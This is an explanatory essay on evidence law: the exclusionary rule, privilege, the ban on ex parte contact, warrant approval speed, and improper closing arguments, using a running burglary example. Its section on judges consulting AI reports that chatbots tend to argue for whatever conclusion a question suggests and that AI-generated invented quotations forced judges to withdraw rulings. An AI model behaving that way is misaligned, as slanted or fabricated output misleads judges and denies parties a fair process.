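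Other studies also found small effects. *Impact of the Exclusionary Rule on Federal Criminal Prosecutions* (1979), by Congress's auditors, the GAO, covered 2,804 cases. Eleven per cent of the defendants whom prosecutors took to court filed Fourth Amendment motions, but search problems accounted for only 0.4 per cent of the cases that prosecutors declined to bring. Nardulli's *Societal Costs of the Exclusionary Rule Revisited* (1987) attributed 1.77 per cent of lost cases in Chicago to exclusion, compared with 0.69 per cent in the medium-sized counties he had studied earlier. Local lawyers and judges didn't consider most of the lost Chicago cases serious.

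The majority in *Leon* pointed out that a small percentage can still be a large number of people. Out of a million felony arrests, 2.35 per cent is 23,500. But suppression doesn't cause all of those losses. If the police had obeyed the law and stayed out of Cole's garage, they wouldn't have found the necklace either. When the police had no lawful way to get the evidence, the conviction is lost because of the right to be free from illegal searches. Suppression causes further losses only when the police could have got the evidence lawfully but didn't, and the exceptions deal with many of those cases.

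Counting lost cases also misses any effect on how the police behave. Atkins and Rubin (2003), in *Effects of Criminal Procedure on Crime Rates*, tried to measure this by using the fact that *Mapp* changed the law in the twenty-four states that had been admitting illegally obtained evidence, but not in the twenty-four that already excluded it. After the decision, crime rose in the states that had to change, by between 3 per cent for larceny and 30 per cent for assault. They think police replaced searches with less effective methods.

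I doubt that suppression increased assaults by as much as 30 per cent. Prosecutors usually prove assault with witnesses, whereas larceny cases often depend on finding the stolen goods, so larceny should have risen more. Perhaps police who searched less also seized fewer weapons. But many other changes in the 1960s affected some states more than others, and some of them may have influenced violent crime. If Atkins and Rubin are right, their result is also strong evidence that suppression changes what police do, which its defenders have had trouble proving. We would still need to know how many of the abandoned searches were illegal.

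A study by the Police Executive Research Forum found that when the Court relaxed the rule in *Leon*, police and prosecutors did not respond by making administrative changes to how they handled search warrants. This is mildly reassuring about the good-faith exception for warrants, but it doesn't apply to warrantless searches.

### Making the police pay instead

If the aim is to deter the police, a court could admit the necklace and let Cole sue. Dorf on Law's *Exclusion or Damages* (2009) reports that Rubin favours replacing suppression with civil damages. This would let the jury hear reliable evidence and would compensate innocent people whose homes the police searched, whereas suppression gives them nothing.

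Alternatives to suppression have a less encouraging record in practice. In 1949 the Supreme Court left states free to choose their own remedies, and in *Mapp* it concluded that the alternatives had failed. Scalia argued in *Hudson* that things had improved since then, because victims could now sue cities as well as individual officers, courts could make the losing side pay the victim's lawyer, and police forces had become more professional. Ginsburg replied in *Herring* that damages are unavailable for most Fourth Amendment violations, since officers usually commit them out of zeal rather than malice. Juries may also be reluctant to award damages to a criminal. A good system of damages would probably be better than suppression, but abolishing suppression before such a system exists would leave many people with no remedy.

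### How other countries decide

The New York Times reported in 2009 that American courts automatically suppress physical evidence in some types of cases, while other countries weigh the interests case by case or rely on discipline, lawsuits and prosecutions to control the police.

In England, section 78 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 lets a judge exclude prosecution evidence if admitting it would make the proceedings so unfair that the court ought not to admit it. Because the test is the fairness of the trial, judges usually admit reliable physical evidence, and would probably admit Cole's necklace. In *R v Khan* (1996), police had secretly fixed a listening device to a house without legal authority and recorded Khan discussing his part in importing heroin. The House of Lords, then the highest court, upheld the use of the recording. The European Court of Human Rights later found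 that the police had violated Khan's privacy but that his trial was fair.

Canadian judges must exclude evidence obtained through a violation of the defendant's constitutional rights if using it would bring the administration of justice into disrepute. Under *R v Grant* (2009), they consider how serious the police misconduct was, how much it affected the defendant's protected interests, and how much society would lose if the court couldn't decide the case on its merits. Toronto police unlawfully detained Donnohue Grant and questioned him until he admitted having a gun. The Supreme Court of Canada admitted the gun because the officers had made an understandable mistake in an unclear area of law. On the same day, in *R v Harrison*, it excluded 35 kilograms of cocaine that an officer had found by stopping a car without proper grounds and searching it. The officer also gave misleading testimony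 about his reasons.

The Canadian test still reflects a concern with integrity that American courts have largely abandoned. It is meant to protect the long-term reputation of the justice system, and the Canadian court explicitly denied trying to punish the police. But flexible tests are harder to predict. An officer deciding whether to open a garage door can't easily tell how serious a judge will later find the intrusion, so a balancing test may be fairer in each case but deter less.

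Courts are less willing to weigh the value of evidence against the wrong done to obtain it when that wrong is severe. In 2002 Magnus Gäfgen kidnapped and killed an eleven-year-old boy in Frankfurt. Police believed the boy might still be alive and threatened Gäfgen with severe pain unless he revealed where the boy was. He told them, and they found the body. The German court refused to use what he had said under the threat or in later interviews, but it admitted the body and other physical evidence. Gäfgen then confessed again at his trial.

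In *Gäfgen v. Germany* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights held that the threat was inhuman treatment, but by eleven votes to six it found the trial fair. The conviction rested on the new confession, and the German court had used the physical evidence only to check it. The European Court held that using evidence obtained by torture always makes a trial unfair, whereas using physical evidence obtained by lesser ill-treatment does so only if it affects the outcome. The dissenters doubted that anyone could separate the last confession from the evidence already in court. Gäfgen knew that the prosecution had the body, so he probably saw little point in denying the crime. Punishing officers directly is an alternative to excluding evidence only if the authorities are willing to do it, and the European Court criticised the German courts for imposing only small suspended fines on the officers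 in this case.

### Rules that protect useful conduct

The same reasoning can work in reverse. Courts refuse some evidence so that people won't avoid doing useful things for fear of creating it.

Suppose a customer falls on a shop's steps, and the next day the owner fits a handrail. The customer's lawyer wants to tell the jury about the handrail because it suggests that the steps were dangerous. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars this use of a later repair. Without the rule, a $500 handrail that raised the chance of losing a $50,000 lawsuit by ten percentage points would have an expected cost of $5,500. An owner who thought only about money might then leave the steps as they were until the case was over. The rule removes the extra $5,000. The lawyer may still mention the handrail for other purposes, such as proving that the owner controlled the steps if the owner denies it.

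The rule leads to earlier repairs only if the owner knows about it and would otherwise have delayed. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), California's Supreme Court doubted that large manufacturers would delay, because a company selling thousands of defective vehicles would face many more lawsuits if it didn't fix them. The court therefore refused to apply the state's version of the rule to claims about defective products. Federal rule-makers did the opposite in 1997, extending Rule 407 to such claims.

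Rule 408 protects settlement talks. If the owner offers the customer $10,000 to drop the case, the customer can't use the offer to prove that the owner was at fault. The offer may be weak evidence anyway, since people often pay to avoid the trouble of a trial. But even a revealing offer is inadmissible for this purpose, because otherwise a careful lawyer would advise the owner never to make one.

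Lawyer-client privilege applies this idea to private conversations. If Cole tells his lawyer that he broke the window, the prosecutor can't make the lawyer repeat it. Bentham thought the privilege mostly helped the guilty, since an innocent client has nothing to hide. Its defenders answer that innocent people don't always know which facts will hurt them, and that a lawyer who hears only part of the story gives bad advice. In *Swidler & Berlin v. United States* (1998), the Supreme Court held that the privilege usually continues after the client dies, while admitting that research on whether clients would otherwise talk less was limited and inconclusive. The privilege doesn't cover a client who asks for help with a future crime, because courts don't want to encourage such conversations.

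These rules may keep less evidence from courts than they appear to. If Cole would have kept quiet without the privilege, abolishing it wouldn't give the jury his admission. Courts lose only the evidence that people would have created even without the protection, and nobody has measured that loss well.

### Evidence and behaviour outside court

Economists have applied similar reasoning to previous convictions. Joel Schrag and Suzanne Scotchmer (1994) and Chris Sanchirico (2001) studied how evidence at trial affects what people do beforehand. A person has a reason to obey the law only to the extent that obeying makes conviction less likely.

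In an invented example, Cole is deciding whether to commit a burglary. If juries don't hear about his criminal record, he has a 50 per cent chance of conviction if he does it and a 5 per cent chance if he doesn't, because the police may suspect him anyway. If juries do hear about it, the chances are 70 and 40 per cent. Admitting the record makes conviction more likely in both cases, but it reduces the difference from 45 points to 30, so the threat of conviction deters him less. Sanchirico argues that courts interested in deterrence should prefer evidence that the crime leaves behind, such as blood on a window, to evidence about the sort of person the defendant already was. This argument holds even if jurors judge the record correctly. However, admitting records might deter people from committing a first offence, because juries would hear about it in any later trial.

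In *The Wrong Kind of Information*, Kuvalekar, Ramos and Schneider (2022) consider people who want to do the right thing but worry that a court won't believe them. If a doctor tries a risky treatment for good reasons and it fails, a court can see the laboratory test but not what the doctor noticed while examining the patient. The doctor may therefore follow the test even when the examination gives a good reason not to.

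In their model's illustrative example, the treatment would work for 9 patients in 13, and the doctor's examination is right 75 per cent of the time. A success is worth 1 point, a failure −1 and no treatment 0. The 55 per cent of doctors who are conscientious share these values. The others gain a point from every treatment, perhaps because they charge for it. Treatment is worthwhile if either the test or the examination is favourable. The court sets a penalty in advance for treatments that fail after an unfavourable test.

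| | Test is right 74% of the time | Test is right 76% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest penalty that stops a self-interested doctor from treating when both signs are bad | 1.26 | 1.24 |
| Largest penalty at which a conscientious doctor still treats when only the test is bad | 1.37 | 1.13 |
| Successes minus failures per 100 patients, with the best penalty | 51 | 48 |

With the less accurate test, a penalty of 1.3 stops the bad treatments without deterring the good ones, but no penalty can do this with the better test. A bad result from the better test is a stronger sign that the treatment will fail, so the conscientious doctor is more afraid of punishment and less confident of helping the patient. The court's best option is to stop the self-interested doctors, even though this also deters conscientious doctors from giving some good treatments.

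A large enough improvement in the test still makes patients better off, and so does any improvement in the doctor's own examination. Kuvalekar and colleagues vary the quality of the evidence, not whether the court may hear it, so their result doesn't directly support exclusion. Hiding the test from the court might make matters worse, because the court would then have to treat all failures alike.

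## Why may one side not speak to the judge alone?

In the private letter to the judge in Cole's case, the prosecutor reports that a reliable informant calls Cole a professional burglar. If the prosecutor instead puts the same sentence in a written argument against bail and sends Cole's lawyer a copy, the judge may read it. The informant is no more reliable than before, but Cole's lawyer can now reply that the informant is awaiting trial himself and hopes for a lighter sentence.

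The ban on ex parte contact controls how information reaches the judge, whatever the information is. Other rules, on hearsay and character, would still keep the informant's claim from Cole's jury. The ban makes sense even when the judge is good at weighing evidence, because an experienced judge who reads the letter can allow for the prosecutor's wish to win but not for a fact that nobody has told her. Cole also has a right to answer what people say about him, which would matter even if the judge could guess his reply.

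### What a judge may hear in private

American states write their own codes of conduct for judges, mostly based on a model from the American Bar Association (ABA), a national organisation of lawyers. Under the ABA's *Rule 2.9 Ex Parte Communications*, a judge must not "initiate, permit, or consider" ex parte communications about a case that is pending or about to begin. The word "consider" covers letters the judge never asked for. The ban also covers communications with people who have no part in the case, and the comments to the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Rule 2.9 Ex parte communications* (2015) mention law teachers as an example.

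The model rule has five exceptions. A judge may talk to one side about scheduling, administration or an emergency, but not about the substance of the case. She must reasonably believe nobody will gain an advantage from the conversation, and must promptly tell the other side what she heard. She may take written advice on the law from a disinterested expert if she tells the parties beforehand whom she will ask and about what, and lets them respond to the advice. She may consult her staff and other judges, provided she tries to avoid hearing facts that aren't in the case record and makes the decision herself. If the parties agree, she may meet each side separately to try to settle the case. Finally, she may have any private contact the law expressly authorises, such as hearing a police request for a search warrant.

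The parties therefore see a law professor's advice to the judge but not a law clerk's, even if both have read the same cases and reached the same conclusion.

A judge who accidentally reads the prosecutor's letter must promptly tell both sides what was in it and give them a chance to respond. This repairs much of the damage, because the letter then works like an ordinary written argument. In 2017, a large number of emails about President Trump's travel ban reached the judges of a federal appeals court before its technical staff could filter them out. The court's clerk sent all the parties a notice about them, as *Judicial Ex Parte Communication Laws and Policies* (2017) recounts.

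The remedy works only if the judge discloses the private conversation. The National Center for State Courts' *Ex Parte Communications* summarises a New York case from 2017 in which two sources told a judge privately that a defendant had violated a protection order. The judge did not disclose these conversations, but he repeated the accusation as fact at a pre-trial conference and again when he accepted the defendant's guilty plea. The state's judicial conduct commission publicly admonished him.

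### Facts the judge looks up

Rule 2.9 also forbids judges to investigate the facts of a case themselves. Suppose the police say they could see the stolen silver through Cole's garage window from the street, and the judge has to decide whether to believe them. She looks up the house on an online map and sees a tall hedge blocking the view. But the picture is three years old, and Cole cut the hedge down last spring. The prosecutor could have told her this if he had known she was looking.

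The ABA confirmed in a formal opinion that the ban covers judges looking up facts on the internet. The American Judges Association's *I Will Just Look it Up on the Internet* (2018) gives one of the ABA's reasons, that online information may be fleeting, biased, misleading or false. According to the ABA Journal's *May judges search the internet for facts?*, the ABA further objected to a judge also acting as advocate and witness, and insisted that decisions rest on evidence available to all the parties.

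Judges may still research the law online and look up facts that are generally known and beyond reasonable dispute, such as what day of the week a date fell on. They can't avoid the ban by asking a clerk or an intern to do the searching, according to the ABA Journal's *Opinion warns against judges doing online research on facts related to cases*. It also reports that some states let judges consult court files, and that Montana's judges may use online court records at bail and sentencing hearings.

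In much of continental Europe, judges routinely investigate the facts themselves, but their findings go into a file that the parties' lawyers can read. That arrangement wouldn't resolve the American worry about mixing roles, but it would have solved the problem of the hedge.

### A dinner during the air traffic controllers' strike

In August 1981 PATCO, a union of American air traffic controllers, went on an illegal strike. The three-member Federal Labor Relations Authority had to decide whether the union should lose its right to represent the controllers. At their first formal meeting on the case, on 21 September, members Frazier and Applewhaite favoured revoking that right, while the chairman, Haughton, preferred to suspend it.

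That evening Applewhaite had dinner with a friend, Albert Shanker, the president of a large teachers' union. Shanker had arranged the dinner because he thought revocation was too harsh and wanted to tell him so in person. They talked mostly about other things, but for the last ten or fifteen minutes Shanker gave his views on how to punish a striking union. He made no threats or promises. For more than two weeks afterwards, Applewhaite looked for a compromise with the chairman. When they couldn't agree, he voted for revocation.

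The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that reviewed the decision in *PATCO v. FLRA* (1982), ordered a special hearing into private contacts with the agency. It found Shanker's behaviour unacceptable and thought Applewhaite should have ended the conversation. But it let the decision stand. Under its test, improper contact cancels an agency's decision only if it has "irrevocably tainted" the process and made the result unfair. To decide this, judges may consider:

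- how serious the contact was
- whether it may have influenced the decision
- whether the party who made the contact benefited
- whether the other side knew what had passed and could respond
- whether a new hearing would serve any purpose

The conversation was short, and the agency voted against the side Shanker favoured. His arguments were also much the same as those PATCO had made openly, so the government's lawyers had already had a chance to answer them.

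The court was less concerned about a second contact. The Secretary of Transportation had telephoned Frazier and Applewhaite to ask for a quick decision. Applewhaite told him to put the request in writing, and that afternoon the aviation authority formally asked the agency to cut a 25-day deadline to seven days. PATCO asked for 60 days, and the agency settled on 19. PATCO could oppose the request once it was in writing, and the court saw no sign that the phone calls had harmed the union.

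The reasoning about the dinner is less reassuring, because it depends on the outcome. If Applewhaite and Haughton had agreed on a suspension, it would have been very hard to tell whether Haughton or Shanker had persuaded Applewhaite. Applewhaite denied that the dinner had affected him even temporarily, but the mock jurors who saw photographs of a murder victim also thought they had judged the case fairly. This is a good reason to ban such conversations in advance rather than rely on a court to work out their effect later.

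Some courts are stricter than the D.C. Circuit was. FEDweek describes a federal employee whose manager heard negative comments about her from two people before deciding on her discipline. She learned of the comments only from the decision letter. A review board called the conversations harmless because they hadn't improperly determined the outcome. An appeals court disagreed, citing a 1999 ruling that "new and material information" received in this way undermines the employee's constitutional right to a fair process. The Shanker dinner might still have been acceptable under that standard, since Shanker apparently told Applewhaite nothing new.

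### Hearings with one side missing

If the police had to invite Cole to argue against a search of his garage, he would have time to move the silver. Courts therefore hear requests for search warrants from the police alone. They may also grant an emergency order against someone before hearing their side, for example to stop them from destroying property.

When a judge hears only one side, some rules are meant to make up for the missing opponent. Lawyers normally needn't volunteer facts that hurt their own side, but the ABA's rules for lawyers require them to disclose all the important facts in an ex parte hearing, including the unfavourable ones. Emergency orders expire quickly unless the other side gets a hearing. A defendant can challenge a search warrant by asking the court to suppress the evidence, but only after the search has happened.

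*Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) is the largest empirical study of the warrant system so far. It covers over 33,000 applications that Utah police and prosecutors submitted electronically over three years. Excluding applications that officers withdrew, judges approved more than 93 per cent on first submission and 98 per cent eventually. The median review took three minutes, and judges approved one warrant in ten within sixty seconds of opening it.

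An approval rate of 98 per cent doesn't prove that judges are making mistakes, because 98 per cent of applications may deserve approval. Officers know roughly what judges want and have little reason to submit applications that will fail. A strict judge might even approve a larger share than a lax one. If her reputation discourages all the weak applications, she can approve 99 per cent of what she sees without error, while a lax colleague who attracts weak ones rejects 5 per cent and still approves some that are bad.

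It also isn't clear what a correct decision would be. The police need "probable cause", roughly a good reason to expect that the search will find evidence. When researchers asked 166 judges in 1982 what level of certainty this required, the answers ranged from 10 to 90 per cent.

The review times are harder to explain away. Among approved applications, the median length was 979 words, which an ordinary reader would need about four minutes to get through. Judges can skip standard passages that they have seen many times, so de Figueiredo and colleagues looked separately at warrants that judges had approved within a minute, leaving out drink-driving cases and resubmissions. The median statement of facts in these was 438 words long, and the median review took 43 seconds. A judge who read only the facts would have had to read about 600 words a minute. (Electronic systems aren't entirely to blame,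 as a 1985 study of 84 warrant proceedings found a median of two minutes and twelve seconds.)

Approval rates also vary a good deal between judges. Within a single district, some judges approved nearly every application while others approved fewer than 80 per cent. Part of the difference may come from the applications each judge received, since the courts don't assign applications at random, and officers told the researchers that they sometimes wait for a more favourable judge to come on duty.

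De Figueiredo and colleagues read 231 approved warrants chosen at random, and 40 of those approved very quickly, to see whether any approvals were wrong. Several had little support. In one, police had found a stolen gun under a passenger's seat and wanted DNA from both people in the car, but their application never explained what the DNA would show. A judge took 46 seconds to approve nearly 2,700 words of detailed argument for entering a home at night without knocking. Another judge spent 39 seconds on a request to search a phone and signed a warrant that named no owner, so taken literally it let the police seize anybody's rose gold iPhone with a clear case and a broken screen protector.

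The study doesn't estimate how many approvals were mistaken. It also has the text of approved applications only, so it can't show whether judges refused any good ones. But its examples show that judges approve some bad applications, including some with faults they could have spotted by reading more slowly.

Reading more slowly wouldn't show a judge the facts that the police leave out. De Figueiredo and colleagues suggest having other judges audit a random sample of decisions, and telling judges whether the searches they approved found anything, which they seldom learn now. Both ideas would make judges more careful, but an auditor who sees only the police's account would miss the same facts as the first judge.

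### Secret surveillance

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court hears the US government's requests to monitor suspected spies and terrorists. The targets aren't present and usually never find out. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, reported seventeen significant errors and omissions in four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. For example, the FBI hadn't told the court that Page had for years been an approved contact of another government agency, and had given that agency information about his dealings with Russian intelligence officers. Page could have told the court this if he had been there. The Justice Department later conceded that it had lacked sufficient grounds for at least two of the four orders.

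The inspector general found no evidence that the agents who prepared the applications had deliberately misled the court, but he didn't find their explanations satisfactory. He then checked 29 other applications to see whether the Page case was unusual. The FBI is supposed to keep a file of documents supporting every factual claim it makes to the court. In March 2020 he reported that the FBI couldn't produce this file for four of the 29. The other 25 all contained apparent errors or poorly supported claims, an average of about 20 each.

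Many of these errors were small, and the Justice Department later told the court that none of those it had confirmed undermined the grounds for surveillance. That may be true, but the targets couldn't dispute it either.

Congress had already given the court a partial substitute for the missing opponent. Since 2015 the court has been able to appoint outside lawyers to advise it, and it must normally do so when a case raises a new or significant legal question. In January 2020 the court appointed David Kris, a former Justice Department official, to assess the FBI's plans for avoiding further mistakes, and he told the court they were insufficient. In 2024 Congress required the court to appoint an adviser when it reviews the government's rules for a large programme that monitors foreigners abroad, unless it has a good reason not to.

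Such advisers can challenge the government's legal arguments and notice gaps in its evidence. But they can't ask the target for his side of the story, which in the Page case included some of the missing facts.

### Judges who consult AI

A judge who asks a chatbot about a case is having a private conversation about it, with nobody there to correct the answer. Many judges now do something like this. Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) surveyed a random sample of 502 federal judges for *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, and 112 responded. Of those, more than 60 per cent had used an AI tool in their judicial work, mostly for legal research, and 22 per cent used one at least weekly. Judges with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to reply, so the true figures could be higher or lower.

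*Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings* (Wu, 2026) describes how Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas and a co-author of the survey, uses AI. He feeds the parties' filings into an AI tool to get a timeline of the case. He may also ask it for questions to put to a lawyer or for weaknesses in the plaintiff's argument, and he sometimes has it draft a ruling once he has made up his mind. He says he does his own preparation and uses AI as "an extra set of eyes".

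If a defence lawyer privately sent Rodriguez a list of weaknesses in the plaintiff's argument, that would plainly be an ex parte contact. It is unsettled whether the same list counts as one when it comes from software. Rule 2.9 also bars "other communications made to the judge outside the presence of the parties". A team set up by state chief justices and court administrators considered this wording in *AI & the courts*, the National Center for State Courts' interim guidance from 2024. The team concluded that AI output "could arguably be viewed as information outside the case" and that relying on it could also break the ban on independent investigation.

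By contrast, the Pennsylvania Judicial Ethics Advisory Board's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) doesn't discuss Rule 2.9 or ex parte contact. The board may think the rule doesn't apply, or it may not have considered it. The state's Supreme Court has allowed judges and their staff to use generative AI, within limits, since 8 December 2025, and the board issued its guidance two days later. The guidance tells judges to learn how the tools work, check everything they produce as they would review the work of a law clerk or paralegal, and never let them replace a judge's own decision or assessment of a witness.

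*Artificial Intelligence for Lawyers and Judicial Officers*, a non-binding guide from April 2026 by the staff of the Ohio Board of Professional Conduct, compares AI both to an internet search and to a first-year law clerk. It warns that a judge who researches the law with a general chatbot may come across news reports or other facts about the parties that are not in evidence. It gives the same advice as for internet searches, where learning disputed facts can disqualify a judge from the case. But it also tells judges to treat AI like a first-year law clerk and check its citations, and it advises against having AI write the first draft of a decision. In March 2026, the Los Angeles County Superior Court announced a year-long pilot of an AI tool that can help judges with research and draft rulings on certain civil motions.

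The comparison with a law clerk is somewhat persuasive. Judges have long discussed cases with their clerks in private, and nobody expects them to send the parties a transcript. A tool that only searches published cases is also much like the legal databases judges have used for decades. On this view, the judge needs to verify what the tool produces but has no reason to tell anyone about using it.

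Neither comparison fits perfectly. A database returns documents that both sides can look up, whereas a chatbot may return an argument. A clerk works for the judge, knows which facts are in the record, and can face discipline for introducing facts outside it. The Ohio guide also repeats a warning from a Louisiana judge, Scott Schlegel, that these tools tend to build a case for whatever conclusion the question suggests. Clerks may do this too, but a good clerk will sometimes tell the judge she is wrong.

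Checking citations won't reveal every problem. In 2025 two federal judges withdrew or corrected rulings after lawyers noticed invented quotations and other errors, which the judges attributed to AI use by a clerk and an intern. The lawyers could catch these errors because the published rulings contained them, but they would have had no way to notice a one-sided argument that persuaded the judge without appearing in the text.

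Which comparison is best probably depends on what the judge asks. If the judge in Cole's case used a chatbot, Rule 2.9 might apply like this:

| What the judge asks for | Closest human equivalent | What the rule would require |
|---|---|---|
| Published cases about searches of garages | Using a legal database | No notice to the parties |
| A timeline based on the filings | Asking a law clerk | No notice, but the judge must try to avoid facts outside the record |
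| The weak points in Cole's argument | Asking a law clerk, or an outside legal expert | No notice if the tool is like a clerk; notice and a chance to respond if it is like an expert |
| Whether a hedge hid Cole's garage that night | Investigating the facts herself | She must not ask |

The third row is the difficult one. The judge could treat the chatbot as an outside expert and send both sides her question and its answer, so that Cole's lawyer could reply to the supposed weaknesses. But a question only about Cole's weak points would also show the lawyers which way she was leaning. The Ohio guide advises judges not to type anything into a public AI tool that might reveal their thinking about a pending case, and many judges would not want to reveal it to the parties either.

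## Which arguments, as distinct from evidence, do courts refuse to hear?

Suppose the judge asks a chatbot for the weak points in Cole's argument and sends the answer to both sides. One point is that nobody else supports Cole's claim that he was asleep. His lawyer can check this against the file and reply to it, and it doesn't matter who or what wrote it. Another is that Cole's phone was near the house that night. If there is nothing about a phone in the file, the lawyer will want to know where that claim came from.

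The remark about the alibi is an argument, while the remark about the phone is offered as evidence. To accept evidence, the hearer must trust a source, such as a witness, a document or a machine. An argument starts from what the hearer already has and proceeds by steps the hearer can check, so a hearer who has checked them can safely accept a sound argument even from a notorious liar.

Jurors need arguments because, unlike the ideal reasoner in Good's theorem, they don't automatically draw every conclusion the evidence supports. Suppose one witness says on Monday that the burglar bled on the glass, and another says on Thursday that Cole's hands were unmarked the morning after the burglary. Some jurors will connect the two statements only if Cole's lawyer points out the connection.

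Courts restrict arguments much less than they restrict evidence. A lawyer may draw far-fetched conclusions in a closing speech, and the judge will usually leave the other side to rebut them, which it can do immediately using the same evidence. A judge who excluded every unsound argument would also be deciding much of the case herself.

In *Herring v. New York* (1975), which is unrelated to *Herring v. United States*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that even a judge sitting without a jury can't refuse to hear the defence's closing argument. The argument may make no difference in most such trials, but the judge can't tell which trials those are until she has heard it.

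### What a lawyer may not say in a closing speech

There are still some things the prosecutor may not say to Cole's jury:

| What the prosecutor says | Why the judge should stop him |
|---|---|
| The police suspect Cole of three other burglaries in the same street. | No witness has said so, and Cole's lawyer has nobody to question about it. |
| In twenty years I have never been so sure that a man was guilty. | Jurors would be relying on the prosecutor's word, and may think he knows something they don't. |
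| Convict him, or no family in this city will sleep safely again. | Fear of burglars has no bearing on whether Cole is one. |
| Imagine lying in bed and hearing the glass break downstairs. | It asks jurors to judge the case as if they were the victim. |

When the prosecutor mentions other burglaries or vouches for his own case, he is giving evidence without taking an oath or facing cross-examination, so the ban on both kinds of remark follows from the distinction between evidence and argument. If the appeals to fear and to the jurors' imagination work, they probably do so by lowering the standard of proof jurors apply, as learning about Cole's record might. Lawyers call the request that jurors imagine themselves as the victim a "golden rule" argument. Courts also forbid it in civil cases, where a lawyer might ask jurors how much money they would want for a broken leg.

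A lawyer may still speak with feeling about what the evidence shows, so it is hard to separate proper argument from improper. Voice for Victims summarises a 1993 Arizona murder case, *State v. Bible*, in which the prosecutor told jurors they had a duty to protect the victim's rights as well as the defendant's. The state's Supreme Court called this improper, because a jury's job is to find the facts, but did not consider the error fundamental.

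### Willie Darden's trial

Willie Darden was on weekend leave from a Florida prison when, according to the prosecution, he murdered a man while robbing a furniture shop. In his closing argument, a prosecutor called him an animal who shouldn't leave his cell without a leash, and said he wished he could see Darden with his face blown away by a shotgun. The jury convicted Darden, and he was sentenced to death.

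Every court that reviewed the speech condemned it, including the U.S. Supreme Court. But in *Darden v. Wainwright* (1986), five of the Court's nine justices let the conviction stand. As Punch and Jurists' *Darden v. Wainwright* summarises their test, an improper speech overturns a conviction only if it "so infected the trial with unfairness" that the defendant was denied due process. The majority thought the evidence against Darden was strong. The prosecutors hadn't misstated it, and the judge had told the jurors that the lawyers' arguments weren't evidence.

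The majority also relied on the defence's chance to reply. OpenJurist's *Darden v. L Wainwright*, an earlier ruling in the same case, explains that a Florida rule let Darden's lawyer speak before and after the prosecutors. The lawyer had introduced the idea that an "animal" had committed the crime, and in his final speech he could use the prosecutors' language against them.

That is a reasonable answer to a bad argument, but a weaker one to an insult. Cole's lawyer can show that a conclusion doesn't follow from the evidence, but can't easily refute the wish to see a man without a face. The instruction to the jury isn't very reassuring either, because a similar instruction achieved little in the 1985 experiment on previous convictions.

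Results like this are common. *Prosecutors' Closing Arguments at the Penalty Trial* describes appeal courts using various doctrines to avoid reversing convictions over improper speeches. One exception came a year before *Darden*, in *Caldwell v. Mississippi*. A defence lawyer had stressed to jurors the gravity of choosing between life and death, and the prosecutor answered that their decision wasn't final because a higher court would review it. This gave jurors a misleading picture of their own role, and they had no easy way to know that. The Supreme Court overturned the death sentence.

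Experimenters, unlike an appeal court, can rerun a trial without the speech. Judy Platania and Gary Moran (1999) showed mock jurors a filmed sentencing hearing based on a real murder case. Those who heard the prosecutor's improper remarks recommended death significantly more often than those who didn't. Tamara Haegerich and Bette Bottoms (2000) tested an argument close to a golden rule argument, but one that favoured the defence. Their mock jurors were more lenient towards a child accused of killing an abusive father if the defence lawyer had asked them to put themselves in the child's place.

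Both experiments used cases bound to provoke strong feelings, and choosing between life and death is partly a moral decision with no correct answer to check it against. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about whether such speeches cause wrongful convictions in ordinary trials, but they make it harder to assume that speeches condemned by courts are harmless.

### Length and timing

Some limits apply regardless of what the argument says. In a typical appeal, the side that lost files a written brief, the other side answers it, and the first side files a reply. Courts normally ignore any new point in the reply, even one they would have considered in the opening brief, because the opponent has no further chance to respond. A judge who wants to consider the point anyway can let the opponent file another response.

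Courts also limit the length of briefs and oral arguments. In one criminal case, the Arizona Supreme Court (2026) capped supplementary briefs at 20 pages, and in another matter the Arizona Court of Appeals (2026) gave each side 20 minutes to speak. These limits save the judges' time and force lawyers to choose their best points. They also prevent a rich client from overwhelming a poor one with long filings. A judge can enforce them without deciding which arguments are good.

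However, equal page limits can favor the side that makes more bad arguments, because a bad argument often takes less space to make than to refute. If one lawyer fills 20 pages with ten bad arguments, and each takes four pages to refute, the other lawyer can answer only five of them in the same space.

### Arguments that neither side made

American judges are also supposed to decide the issues that the parties raise, a principle called party presentation. The main modern case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Sineneng-Smith* (2020). Evelyn Sineneng-Smith, who ran an immigration consultancy in California, charged clients more than $6,000 each for applications that she knew had missed the deadline, and collected over $3.3 million. A jury convicted her of encouraging people to stay in the country illegally. On appeal she argued that the law didn't cover her conduct, that it was too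 vague, and that her own work was constitutionally protected speech.

The appeal judges were more interested in a different argument, that the law might also punish many other people's protected speech, such as a grandmother begging her grandchild to stay. They invited three outside organisations to address it. At the new hearing, those organisations got 20 minutes and Sineneng-Smith's own lawyer got 10. Her lawyer adopted the argument, and the judges struck the law down.

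The Supreme Court unanimously threw out their decision. Justice Ginsburg wrote that courts rely on the parties to frame the issues and should act as neutral arbiters. But she called this principle "supple, not ironclad" and accepted that judges may sometimes raise a point themselves. According to Pohlman (2022), neither the Supreme Court nor any federal appeals court had previously vacated a lower court's decision for violating the principle. Courts could still hear the argument if a party raised it. When another defendant, Helaman Hansen, did so, the Supreme Court considered the argument and rejected it in 2023.

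The U.S. Supreme Court applied the principle again in *Clark v. Sweeney* (2025). A juror in Jeremiah Sweeney's murder trial had visited the scene of the shooting on his own and told the other jurors about it. The judge dismissed him, and the remaining eleven convicted Sweeney. Sweeney later claimed that his lawyer should have asked to have the other jurors questioned. A federal appeals court ordered a new trial on a different ground, the combined failures of the juror, the judge and the lawyer. The Supreme Court reversed because Sweeney had never raised that ground and the state had never had a chance to answer it.

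In *Party presentation*, Little objects that the Court cited no statute or constitutional provision for the principle, and that judges have long corrected obvious injustices that the lawyers missed. Lawyers also differ in skill and resources, so a strict rule would punish clients for their lawyers' oversights. He agrees that the appeals court should have asked the state to respond before ordering a new trial. That seems better, because the state could have replied and Sweeney wouldn't have lost a possibly good argument.

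### A dead man addresses the judge

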